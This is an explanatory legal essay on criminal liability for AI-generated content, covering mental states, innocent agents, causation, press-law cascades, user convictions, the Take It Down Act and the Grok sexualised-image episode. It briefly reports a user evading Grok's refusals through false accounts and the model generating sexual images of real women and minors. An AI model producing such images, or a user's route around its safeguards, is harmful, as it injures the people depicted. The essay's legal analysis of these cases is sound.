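# Who is criminally responsible for content made with AI

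## How the law assigns blame when a person uses a tool

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to instructions. Some of what it produces is criminal, such as threats, fraudulent letters, fake sexual images of real people, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which in many countries includes images made without a camera. Criminal responsibility for AI content concerns whom, if anyone, a state may convict and punish for such material. The candidates are the user who gave the instructions, the publisher who passed the result on, and the provider that built the model or runs the service.

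Since before computers, courts have usually blamed whoever wrote or published unlawful material, not the manufacturer of the printing press. Lawyers disagree about how far this approach applies to AI. Some would still blame the author or publisher. Others would also blame the provider, since it shaped the system. Still others think some AI output falls into a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person meets the conditions of blame. Lawyers on all sides argue from the same fairly small set of legal ideas.

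### The act and the state of mind

To convict someone of a crime, the prosecution normally has to prove both a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and the state of mind that the offence requires (*mens rea*). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to AI and criminal liability for practising lawyers, explains that the law requires this mental element because a conviction can take away a person's liberty, and society mostly reserves conviction for those who did wrong deliberately.

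The prohibited act varies with the kind of content. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, observes that CSAM is unusual in the European Union because making it is a crime in itself. Terrorist propaganda and non-consensual pornography generally become criminal only when somebody spreads them. A user who generates such material and deletes it before anyone else sees it may therefore have committed a serious crime or no crime, depending on which kind it is.

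The Model Penal Code, a template that American legal scholars drafted for state legislatures, has the clearest scheme for the mental element. It is not itself law, but states have enacted versions of it, including New Hampshire in the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted to replace words like "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms that run from most to least blameworthy. The UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* gives the definitions. A hypothetical case can show how they work. In this case, spreading a false criminal accusation is an offence, and a man posts a chatbot-written article that wrongly calls his neighbour a convicted thief.

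- He acts purposely if smearing the neighbour with a falsehood is what he is trying to do.
- He acts knowingly if he is aware that the accusation is false, even if he only wants to attract readers. (Where an offence involves a result, such as the neighbour losing a job, knowledge means awareness that the result is practically certain.)
- He acts recklessly if he realises there is a substantial risk that the chatbot invented the conviction, has no good reason to run that risk, and posts anyway.
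- He acts negligently if the possibility never crosses his mind, although he ought to have seen it.

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, but only the reckless person is aware of the risk. When a statute does not specify a mental element, the Code treats recklessness as sufficient, but not negligence. To keep people from using a small doubt as an excuse, the Code also treats someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist.

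German law classifies these mental states differently. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026), a joint study by computer scientists, legal scholars and prosecutors, starts from section 15 of the German Criminal Code, which recognises intent and negligence and makes negligence punishable only where a statute expressly provides for it. The lowest form of intent is conditional intent, in which a person foresees a result as possible and accepts it. Someone who sees the same risk but seriously trusts that the result will not occur is merely negligent. An American court would probably call the man with the doubtful article reckless, while a German court would have to decide whether he had accepted that it might be false, in which case he acted with intent. Conditional intent overlaps with American recklessness but, unlike recklessness,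 can support a conviction for an offence that requires intent.

### Why the tool drops out

Criminal offences apply to the conduct of persons. The Model Penal Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. Nobody is guilty under the Code without a voluntary act or a failure to do something they had a duty to do and could have done. Typewriters and image generators are not persons and cannot act under these definitions, so a prosecutor has to look for a person whose movement started the process. Typing a sentence and pressing a key counts as such a movement.

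An ordinary statute against threats applies in the same way whether the defendant used a pen, a telephone or a chatbot. The tool can still matter as evidence, since the instructions a user typed may be the best proof of what he wanted, and some statutes do forbid particular devices. Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in August 2025 that the "law is technology neutral". He was talking about digital assets, but Just Security reaches the same conclusion for AI, that the user's guilt still depends on whether he committed a criminal act with the required intent. Help from a machine does not make him less guilty, just as a friend's help with planning does not make a burglar less guilty.

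Unlike a pen, which puts down only the words the writer chose, a model generates most of the words itself. As a result, there can be a lot of doubt about whether the user intended, or even foresaw, the particular output, though there is seldom doubt about whether he acted.

### The innocent agent

Courts faced a version of this problem long before software, when people committed crimes through others who did not know what they were doing. The classic English example is *R v Michael*, from 1840. Catherine Michael wanted her infant son dead. She gave his nurse, Sarah Stephens, about an ounce of laudanum, a poisonous opium preparation, and told her it was medicine and that the boy should have a teaspoonful every night (LexPlug, in a case brief mistitled *People v. Acosta*). Stephens thought the boy needed no medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave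 him a fatal dose. The defence argued that the other child had caused the death, but the court treated the case as though the mother had given the poison herself (Legum, *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*).

The child who gave the poison performed the prohibited act but was blameless, not knowing what was in the bottle. The woman who had set the events going had the full mental element for murder, so the court attributed the act to her and treated her as the killer. She could not have been a helper, because a helper's guilt depends on somebody else's crime and the child had committed none.

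Events also differed greatly from Michael's plan. The nurse never gave the dose, and someone Michael had not recruited gave it instead, but Michael was still convicted. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a user who gets the unlawful result he wanted from an AI system in a way he did not predict.

Under US federal law, section 2(b) of Title 18 of the United States Code applies to anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if he or another person performed it directly. He is punishable as a principal, meaning as if he had committed the crime himself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like*, Congress abolished the common-law distinctions between principals and those who helped them beforehand in 1909. It added section 2(b) in 1948 to remove any doubt that people who don't carry out the crime themselves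 can be punished as principals. The official note in GovInfo's *Title 18* describes such a person as someone who brings about an essential part of an offence through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". In 1951 Congress inserted the word "willfully" and the phrase "or another", which extended the rule to acts that the defendant could not have committed himself. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2472 Statutory History* still explains the section in these terms, citing a 1995 federal appeals decision.

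An AI model is probably not an "agent" in this sense. Calling the child in *Michael* innocent is meaningful because human beings can be guilty and this one was not. Software cannot be guilty, so calling it innocent means nothing. The other word in the note, "instrumentality", fits it much better. For a user who meant the result, the label has no practical effect, since the note covers both. German law separates committing an offence personally from committing it by using another as an instrument, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues do not need the second category. They treat a user who deliberately requests CSAM as the main offender because he sets the generation in motion.

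Under either label, a person must still have the state of mind the crime requires. Section 2(b) covers only people who willfully cause the act, so a user who honestly expected something harmless is not guilty under it.

### Causation and another person's choice

Some offences require a result, such as a death, and the prosecution must then show that the defendant caused it. In English law an act is a cause if its contribution was more than minimal, and the manufacturer of nearly any tool would meet that test. Manufacturers are protected because a later person's act breaks the chain of causation if it was "free, deliberate and informed", and the law then treats that act alone as the cause. The English jurist Glanville Williams illustrated the rule by saying that urging a man to do something does not cause him to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. *Causation in the Law*,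 a treatise by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, applies the idea to a second person who exploits a situation that someone else created. Unless the two are acting together, the first is normally not responsible for the result.

The leading authority is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), in which the House of Lords considered when a drug supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the buyer freely takes the drug and dies. The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) quotes the answer: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never."

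The *Field* litigation has since tested this rule about as severely as any case is likely to. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, died in 2015 after taking whisky with a prescribed sedative. The prosecution argued that Benjamin Field, who posed as his loving partner, had given him the drink intending to kill him. The trial judge told the jury that Farquhar's decision to drink was informed only if he knew of that intention, and the jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

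In April 2026 a differently composed Court of Appeal (2026) quashed the conviction. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, and Field's secret wish did not change what the act was. On the whisky, Field's position was not materially different from the drug supplier's in *Kennedy*. The prosecution appealed and lost. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, published in December 2026, reports a unanimous judgment that *Kennedy* remains good law. Field faces a retrial, according to Hits Radio's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar*.

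If a supplier who hopes for a death does not cause it merely by supplying the means, a toolmaker who has no such hope looks even less likely to be blamed. A user who knowingly asks an AI system for unlawful material makes a free, deliberate and informed choice, and the provider is further removed from the result than the supplier in *Kennedy* was. This is an argument by analogy, however. Both English cases concern people who died from what they themselves consumed, and the House of Lords warned in *Kennedy* that causation is not a single concept to apply mechanically in every context. Many content offences also require no result, only the making or publishing of the material. And the rule protects the person further removed only to the extent that the later choice was informed. The child in *Michael* did not know about the poison, which is why the mother was still treated as causing the death.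 A user who cannot tell what a system will produce falls somewhere between the drug buyer and the child.

### Secondary liability

A person who helps or encourages someone else's crime, such as a getaway driver, may also be guilty under what is called secondary liability. Under section 2(a) of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence is punishable as a principal. The German criminal code has separate provisions for instigating a crime and for assisting one.

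A helper can be guilty even if the main offender chose freely, because the helper's guilt does not depend on having caused the crime. The Court of Appeal set out the criminal lawyer Andrew Simester's view that courts should hold people in the background responsible, if at all, as accomplices, and should not stretch causation to treat another person's act as theirs. But a person can be an accomplice only if someone else commits the crime. Farquhar committed no crime by drinking, so Field could not be his accomplice. Similarly, if the user of an AI system is innocent, a case against the provider for helping him usually fails.

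The mental element is also demanding. Under US federal law, as Just Security summarises it, aiding and abetting requires an intentional act to further the crime, done with the purpose of seeing it succeed, and conspiracy requires a knowing agreement to commit it. German law requires less, since conditional intent can be enough for assistance. However, only human beings can commit crimes in Germany, so a prosecutor would have to charge the individual legally responsible for an AI company. US prosecutors have been able to charge companies themselves since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railroad's illegal rebates.

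### How civil law differs

The state brings a criminal case to condemn and deter, while an injured person usually brings a civil case to get compensation. Panattoni draws roughly this distinction and adds that leaving AI harms to private lawsuits works badly when the injury is to the public and there is no individual victim who could sue.

A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant ordinarily has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* repeats the classic justification for the higher criminal standard, which is that criminal law would lose its moral force if people were left wondering whether the courts condemn the innocent.

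Civil liability also depends much less on a guilty mind. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused the harm. The shortfall need not be gross, whereas the Model Penal Code requires a gross one for criminal negligence. Claims over defective products focus on the product rather than the maker's conduct, and in many legal systems a careful manufacturer is still liable if a defect injured someone. (Whether a chatbot's words are a "product" is contested.) Civil law has other forms of liability without fault, such as an employer's liability for wrongs that employees commit at work. Criminal law also has minor violations that require no mental element, but they are exceptions.

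*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of a Canadian civil tribunal, shows how civil liability can differ from criminal liability. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. A criminal court would not have held the chatbot responsible either. But the customer did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada knew about the false statement, as a prosecutor would have had to in a fraud case. In the United States, a civil claim may also be blocked by Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content provided by others.

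### How an AI system arrives at an output

A language model begins as a set of adjustable numbers called parameters, possibly trillions of them. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model, and a program keeps adjusting the parameters until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. Further training then makes useful answers more likely and forbidden ones less likely. The result is a very complicated formula, not a library of stored replies. For any text so far, it gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

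When someone uses the service, the provider's software puts a system prompt before the user's words. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as rules about tone or forbidden subjects, that the user often never sees. The model processes the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new request as a single text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

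Suppose the text so far is "Last year the mayor was", and the model assigns a probability of 60% to "re-elected", 30% to "ill" and 10% to "arrested". Most users who send this request will get an innocuous sentence, but about one in ten will get the beginning of a criminal accusation. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the paragraph may well add details such as a charge and a courtroom. A user who sends the request ten times has about a 65% chance of seeing "arrested" at least once. Many image generators also involve chance. They start from random visual noise and refine it step by step towards the description, so different noise gives a different picture.

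Providers can reduce the randomness, but the same prompt may still give different results if the earlier conversation differs or the provider has changed the model or the system prompt. Just Security distinguishes this from a deeper unpredictability, where a model turns out to have abilities or habits that its makers did not expect. The first kind creates a problem of proof in court because running a prompt again may not reproduce the output, so saved records of the original exchange can matter a great deal. It also complicates any claim about authorship. The provider trains the model and usually writes the system prompt, and the user writes the request. Nobody picks the random draw, though the provider chose to include it and the user can repeat the request until he likes the result.

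### The people in the chain

"The provider" is often several parties. Just Security distinguishes between the creator, which chooses the training data and builds the model; the operator, a creator that also offers the model to the public through its own service; and the integrator, which builds someone else's model into its own product, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. All three are providers in the broad sense, but the EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system or puts it on the market, a "deployer" uses one in professional activity, and a "distributor" is another party in the supply chain that makes it available.

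Mojica-Hanke and colleagues put the same chain in chronological order, from the model's development and release, through the user's request and the generation of the content, to later steps such as storage or sharing. Once a user downloads a model and runs it on his own computer, the creator generally can't see how it is used. The provider of a hosted service may still be able to monitor requests, update its safeguards or cut the user off. A third party may also have retrained the model between its release and the user's request. The last person in the chain is the publisher, who is often the user but may be a stranger who found the content and forwarded it.

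Panattoni considers it comparatively easy to assign responsibility when a user deliberately produces something criminal, because the person with the criminal intent is directly responsible. Responsibility is much harder to trace when nobody intended the harm. Panattoni connects this difficulty to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result through such an opaque system that it may be impossible to establish whether any one of them could have prevented it.

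## The case for holding the author or publisher responsible

When a user deliberately produces something criminal, the number of other people who contributed to it matters much less. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a letter in the style of a bank's fraud department, telling customers to move their savings into a new account. A bank might ask for the same letter to train its staff, and the model might write it in the same words. But the man fills in his own account number, addresses the letter to an elderly neighbour and posts it.

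He supplied everything that turned the text into fraud. He meant to deceive, he picked the victim, and he could have thrown the letter away at any point before posting it. The engineers who trained the model had never heard of the neighbour. By analogy with *Kennedy*, his choice would probably also keep the provider from counting as the cause of her loss.

The letter is also typical in that nobody could tell from the text alone that it was criminal. An accusation may be unlawful only if it is false, and a sexual image of an adult may be unlawful only if she didn't agree to its publication. The person about to publish often knows these facts or can find them out, but the provider usually can't.

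Deterrence is another reason to hold the author or publisher responsible. The threat of prison works, if at all, on someone who is deciding whether to commit a crime, as the man with the letter is. An engineer who worked on the model a year earlier was not making that decision, and could respond to the threat only by making the model refuse more letters, including the bank's. So the argument for blaming the author or publisher depends on both who deserves punishment and what everyone else would do if the law punished them too. It is strongest for users who wanted the result, and much weaker for users whom the output surprised.

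### The order of blame in press law

Legislatures faced a similar problem with newspapers, where a writer, an editor, a printer and a street seller might all play a part in a criminal libel. Several European countries adopted cascading liability, which puts these people in a fixed order. A prosecutor may generally move to the next person only when the one before cannot be prosecuted.

Belgium's version gives publishers, printers and distributors the most protection. Under Article 25, in the English text of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The Belgian Constitution*, prosecutors cannot charge any of them when the author is known and lives in Belgium. (A "publisher" here is the person or firm that brings out the newspaper or book.) The same article forbids censorship. The two rules are linked because the founders of the Belgian state, who adopted the provision in 1831, worried that printers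 afraid of prosecution would censor authors themselves. A printer who knows that the author will be held responsible for a pamphlet has little reason to check it for legal risk.

Swiss law also starts with the author. Under Article 28 of droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), only the author is liable when someone commits an offence through publication in a medium. If nobody can identify the author or bring him before a Swiss court, liability passes to the responsible editor or, if there is none, to the person responsible for publication. Article 322bis makes their failure to prevent an unlawful publication a separate offence from the author's, punishable by up to three years in prison if the failure was intentional and only a fine if it was negligent. So that people can find out who is responsible for a publication, Article 322 obliges media organisations to tell anyone who asks.

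France reverses the order of author and publisher. Article 42 of its 1881 press law, which is still in force (Legifrance, *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse*, 2018), holds the publication director or publisher responsible first, then the author, then the printer, and finally sellers, distributors and bill-posters. When the director is on trial, Article 43 lets prosecutors charge the author as an accomplice. Under the same article, printing something does not make the printer an accomplice, with narrow exceptions.

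The difference comes from how each country defines the wrong. Belgian and Swiss law first hold responsible the person whose thought was published. In French law, a press offence consists of making something public, so the main offender is whoever had the power to prevent publication, and every periodical must have a named director who holds that power. A 1982 French law on broadcasting, which now also covers websites, follows the same reasoning. It makes the director the main offender only if the message was fixed before the public received it. For a live broadcast, where the director had nothing to check beforehand, the main offender is the author.

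All three systems put the printer, the obvious counterpart of an AI provider, near the end of the order of responsibility. In Belgium and Switzerland, a user who asks for a defamatory article and posts it would be responsible first, assuming a court counts the user as its author. In France, a website that published the article after reviewing it would be responsible first. The provider would be responsible only after others, if at all.

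The analogy is imperfect because a printer receives a finished text, whereas a provider's model writes one. Belgian immunity also lapses when the author is unknown or lives abroad, which must be true of many people who post AI content. In 1999 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that the author-first rule does not cover offences meant to keep certain material out of circulation, such as Holocaust denial and the most serious kinds of pornography. A bookseller can therefore be guilty of distributing such material even if its author is known. CSAM, the most frequently prosecuted kind of AI content, would presumably fall under the same exception.

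### Smith v. California

The United States has no cascade, but the Supreme Court raised a similar concern under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Smith v. California* (1959) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime to have an obscene book in a bookshop, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. Eleazar Smith, a bookseller in the city, received a jail sentence under the ordinance.

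The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, even though it accepted that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who could go to jail for any book on his shelves would stock only books he had inspected. He could not inspect very many, so the public would lose access to books that no legislature could have banned directly. Brennan called the resulting self-censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". The state therefore had to prove that the bookseller was at least somewhat aware of a book's contents.

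In that decision, the Court expressly declined to say what mental element the Constitution requires, so recklessness might be enough. It also said that a jury may infer knowledge from the circumstances even if the bookseller denies having read the book. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Court added that a distributor need only know the character and nature of the material, not that it is legally obscene.

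*Smith* is a good argument against convicting an AI provider merely because its model produced something criminal. A model answers far more requests than any bookseller stocks books. Unlike Smith, a provider can use software to check every output in a fraction of a second, but those checks would also block lawful speech. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 seeks something criminal and that a filter judges 99% of requests correctly. Out of a million requests, the filter would block 99 of the 100 criminal ones, along with about 10,000 lawful ones. If the one it missed could send somebody to prison, the provider would make the filter stricter, which would block more lawful requests.

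Providers already filter for commercial reasons, but a user who finds one chatbot over-cautious can try a competitor. A criminal penalty would push every provider to filter more, leaving that user with fewer alternatives. But *Smith* protects only people who do not know what they are distributing, so it does not help a provider that learns what its system is producing and continues. A prosecutor could also argue that designing a model is quite unlike selling other people's books.

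### Convictions of users

Prosecutors have had little trouble convicting users who intended to make illegal content. In October 2024 a judge at Bolton Crown Court in England sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. Nelson had used 3D-modelling software with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into CSAM, which he made to order and sold online. His convictions included making and distributing indecent images of children. He was also convicted of encouraging customers to rape children, which helps to explain the length of the sentence. The image offences needed no new law, because Parliament had extended the existing one in 1994 to cover "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs.

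A case in the US state of Georgia also involved altered photographs. A man who had stocked drink machines in schools was found guilty in August 2026 on 118 counts of sexual exploitation of children, and was sentenced to 40 years in September. Prosecutors said he had used AI to transform images of minors, and officials said there were more than 150 victims (Croft, 2026, *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*).

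James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the US Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* says he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent them real and AI-generated nude images of themselves, threatened them with rape while mentioning their home addresses, and sent a fake sexual video of one woman to her co-workers. He also used the faces of boys from his community to make child sexual abuse material, and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to such material. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts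 Man Behind Bars* reported that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in September.

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. His case illustrates the argument for blaming the user very well. If one provider had refused him, he could have tried many others, and the hostility towards these particular women was entirely his.

### What the Take It Down Act punishes

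The offence that applied to Strahler's fake images of adults, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, is section 223(h)(3)(A) of Title 47 of the US Code. The text is in the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). A prosecutor has to prove each of the following:

- The defendant knowingly published the image, using an online service, in interstate or foreign commerce.
- The image is a "digital forgery". It must be an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person looking at it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one.
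- The person shown is an adult who did not consent to the publication. Consent to the making of an image does not count as consent to its publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational.

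The last element does not require intent to harm if the victim suffered harm, so someone who knowingly posts a forgery as a joke can be guilty. For images of minors, the prosecutor need not prove lack of consent or harm, but must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence for publishing a forgery is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish one to intimidate, extort or cause distress carries up to 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor. The offence does not cover police work, good-faith medical, scientific and legal uses, or people who publish images of themselves. It also excludes images that count as child pornography or obscene depictions of child abuse, which older statutes punish more heavily.

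Those older statutes account for most of Strahler's 15 years, since the forgery count could account for at most two. The forgery count also could not cover most of the campaign, which took place before the Act became law on 19 May 2025, because American criminal statutes cannot apply to earlier conduct.

Every version of the new offence requires publication or a threat to publish, so a user who makes a fake nude of a colleague but never shows it to anyone or threatens to does not commit it. Padilla, in *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*, notes that the statutory definition also requires uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples. An image therefore does not qualify just because it is degrading, and the status of many fake bikini pictures is in doubt. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Padilla that many of the skimpier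 ones could still be illegal.

The Act treats companies whose services a publisher uses quite differently from the publisher. A platform that hosts user content must remove a reported image within 48 hours, and the Federal Trade Commission can bring a civil case if it fails to. Congress also extended to the new offence an existing defence for anyone who only provides access or connection to a network they do not control. That defence does not cover creating the content, so it is doubtful whether it would protect a provider whose model made the image.

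Prosecutors have also used the Act against sites that publish forgeries. US authorities seized internet domains that carried fake nudes of famous women, and French police arrested a person in Nice on French charges, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries*. No court had convicted anyone when the department announced these accusations.

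### The pen comparison

The best-known statement of the case for blaming users was made in defence of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. At the start of January 2026, people were using Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. An X user called DogeDesigner defended the software: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Musk replied in agreement, as Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* recounts. He wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account repeated the warning, and new terms of service that took effect on 15 January made users responsible for the AI content they create.

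The comparison correctly explains why a deliberate user is guilty. A user who asks Grok for an unlawful image of a particular person has chosen both the act and the victim.

But a model, unlike a pen, adds something of its own. A pen's manufacturer also has no part in what happens after the sale, whereas a provider that hosts a model runs it on its own computers for every request and can block a request or withdraw the feature. Pfefferkorn argued that X could simply have switched off the image tool. Musk's comparison with uploading has a similar problem, because someone who uploads an illegal image already has it, while a Grok user may start with an innocent holiday photograph and have the company's machines create the illegal image.

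These differences don't make the user less guilty. They affect only whether the provider might also be guilty, and the pen comparison cannot settle that, because courts often convict two people of the same crime. The comparison works better when the user has downloaded the model and runs it at home, because its creator then has about as much control over the pictures it makes as a pen manufacturer has over what people write.

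In July 2026 xAI took its position to court by suing Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web, in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, understood this to be the first case an AI company had brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities, evaded Grok's safeguards, and turned non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit images of adults and minors. The criminal charges were still pending when xAI sued, and Harwood had not publicly responded to the civil suit.

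xAI's suit against Harwood is a contract claim in a federal court in Texas. The company wants a declaration that he broke its terms of service, unspecified damages, and an order keeping him off the platform. The complaint quotes Musk's January warning, according to Maruf's *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. xAI also relies on a clause in which users promise to cover any claims and legal costs that arise from their use of Grok or its output. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* finds the suit distasteful, although its writer has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what they do. The article points out that the complaint omits Musk's promotion of the undressing trend, which included posting a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Techdirt also saw no sign that Harwood's alleged victims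 had sued xAI, so it was unclear what he would have to reimburse.

Even a complete victory for xAI would have little bearing on criminal responsibility. The clause determines which party to the contract pays, and it does not bind the people in the photographs or a prosecutor. A promise to reimburse xAI is also useful only if someone else can bring a claim against xAI, so relying on it fits poorly with the company's view of its product as a pen. According to the complaint, Grok's moderation refused Harwood's requests at first. That supports the claim that he acted deliberately, but it also confirms that the company screens individual requests.

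### When nothing is published

The rule is limited in a different way when a user keeps what he makes to himself. The leading U.S. case is *United States v. Anderegg*. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to create hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the messages in October 2023. The government concedes that the images do not depict any real child. It charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a minor under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed.

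On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Anderegg*. Its reasoning rests on three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in his own home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for sexual images of real children, because banning possession helps to destroy a market that depends on abusing them. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on images that only appear to show children, because making them does not involve abusing a child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law that covers only obscene images but applies even if the child does not exist. Anderegg allegedly had obscene virtual images at home, a combination that none of the three decisions had directly addressed.

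In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), published in full by Law.co, the appeals court decided that *Stanley* governs unless there is a compelling reason for an exception, and that the Supreme Court had already rejected each reason the government offered. The government argued, essentially as it had in 2002, that offenders use virtual images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real ones, and that investigators increasingly can't tell the two apart. The court left open whether stronger evidence linking virtual images to abuse would change the result, but said the government had not supplied any. Prosecutors also argued that Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, and the judges replied that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too.

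The possession charge failed because the court found that, on these facts, the Constitution does not allow the government to punish someone for possessing the images at home. It did not find that the provider or anyone else was to blame for them.

The ruling's protection is narrow. It concerns images that involve no real child, and the Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered photographs of real children are closer to the material it allows states to ban. In September 2026 a Utah man received five years in prison for possessing CSAM. The Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026) describes the material as digitally altered, which suggests that it began as real photographs. The ruling also binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It does not apply in other countries such as England, where possessing a realistic computer-made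 image of this kind is an offence.

Anderegg still faces the other three charges. Two of them, distribution and transfer to a minor, fit the ordinary rule that the person who passes on unlawful material is responsible for it. The production charge is harder to justify, because if a man may keep such an image at home, it is not obvious why the state may punish him for making it there. The appeals court did not have to decide that question. Two of its three judges wrote separately that guidance from the Supreme Court would help because the technology has changed so much since 2002. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, was still urging the Court to clarify the law.

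## The case for holding the AI provider responsible as well

Anderegg allegedly ran his image generator on his own laptop, but most people use AI through a hosted service, whose provider handles every request. Those who want to hold providers responsible argue that the provider took part in the crime, as a shopkeeper does if he knowingly sells a burglar the key to somebody's house. They don't usually deny that the user is also guilty.

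### What the provider contributes

Suppose a user gives an AI model a stranger's holiday photograph and types "put her in a bikini". The model generates everything else, including a body that fits her face and skin that matches the light. The more realistic the picture is, the more people will believe it and the more it will harm her. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, made a version of this argument in Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags*. He says the platform creates new material rather than merely carrying out an instruction, so the user and the company can both face criminal and civil liability.

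Making the picture is not enough for a crime, though. Nobody would convict the owner of a photo booth over a print he never saw, even though his booth made it. The rest of the case against providers depends on what they decide and know.

A provider decides what its model learns from, which requests it refuses and when to release it. It also sees far more of how people use the model than any one user does. A company that has received 10,000 requests for fake nudes knows what people do with its product, even if no employee has looked at a single picture. Although it doesn't know whom the next request will hurt, which may matter a lot in a criminal court, it knows enough to change the product.

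The provider may also earn money from the misuse, by charging for the feature or by attracting users with it. Profit is useful mainly as evidence, since most offences do not require it. It can explain why a company left a feature switched on after learning what people did with it.

The last argument is that the provider can prevent the harm most easily. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often make the party that could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost pay for it. The woman in the photograph can protect herself only by keeping pictures of herself off the internet. The police can look for the user afterwards, which takes many hours per case. The provider can change one rule and refuse the request for everybody. But Calabresi was writing about compensation, and being well placed to prevent a crime doesn't make anyone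 guilty of it, just as a landlord who fits cheap locks isn't guilty of a burglary that better ones would have prevented.

### The Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is a good test of these arguments because its account on X both made pictures for users and published them. xAI launched the chatbot in November 2023 and advertised that it would answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected. On 4 August 2025 the company added Grok Imagine, an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. Eleven days earlier, a senior employee had written on X that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. This account comes from Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm wrote for people suing xAI, but these details rest on public statements by the company and its employees.

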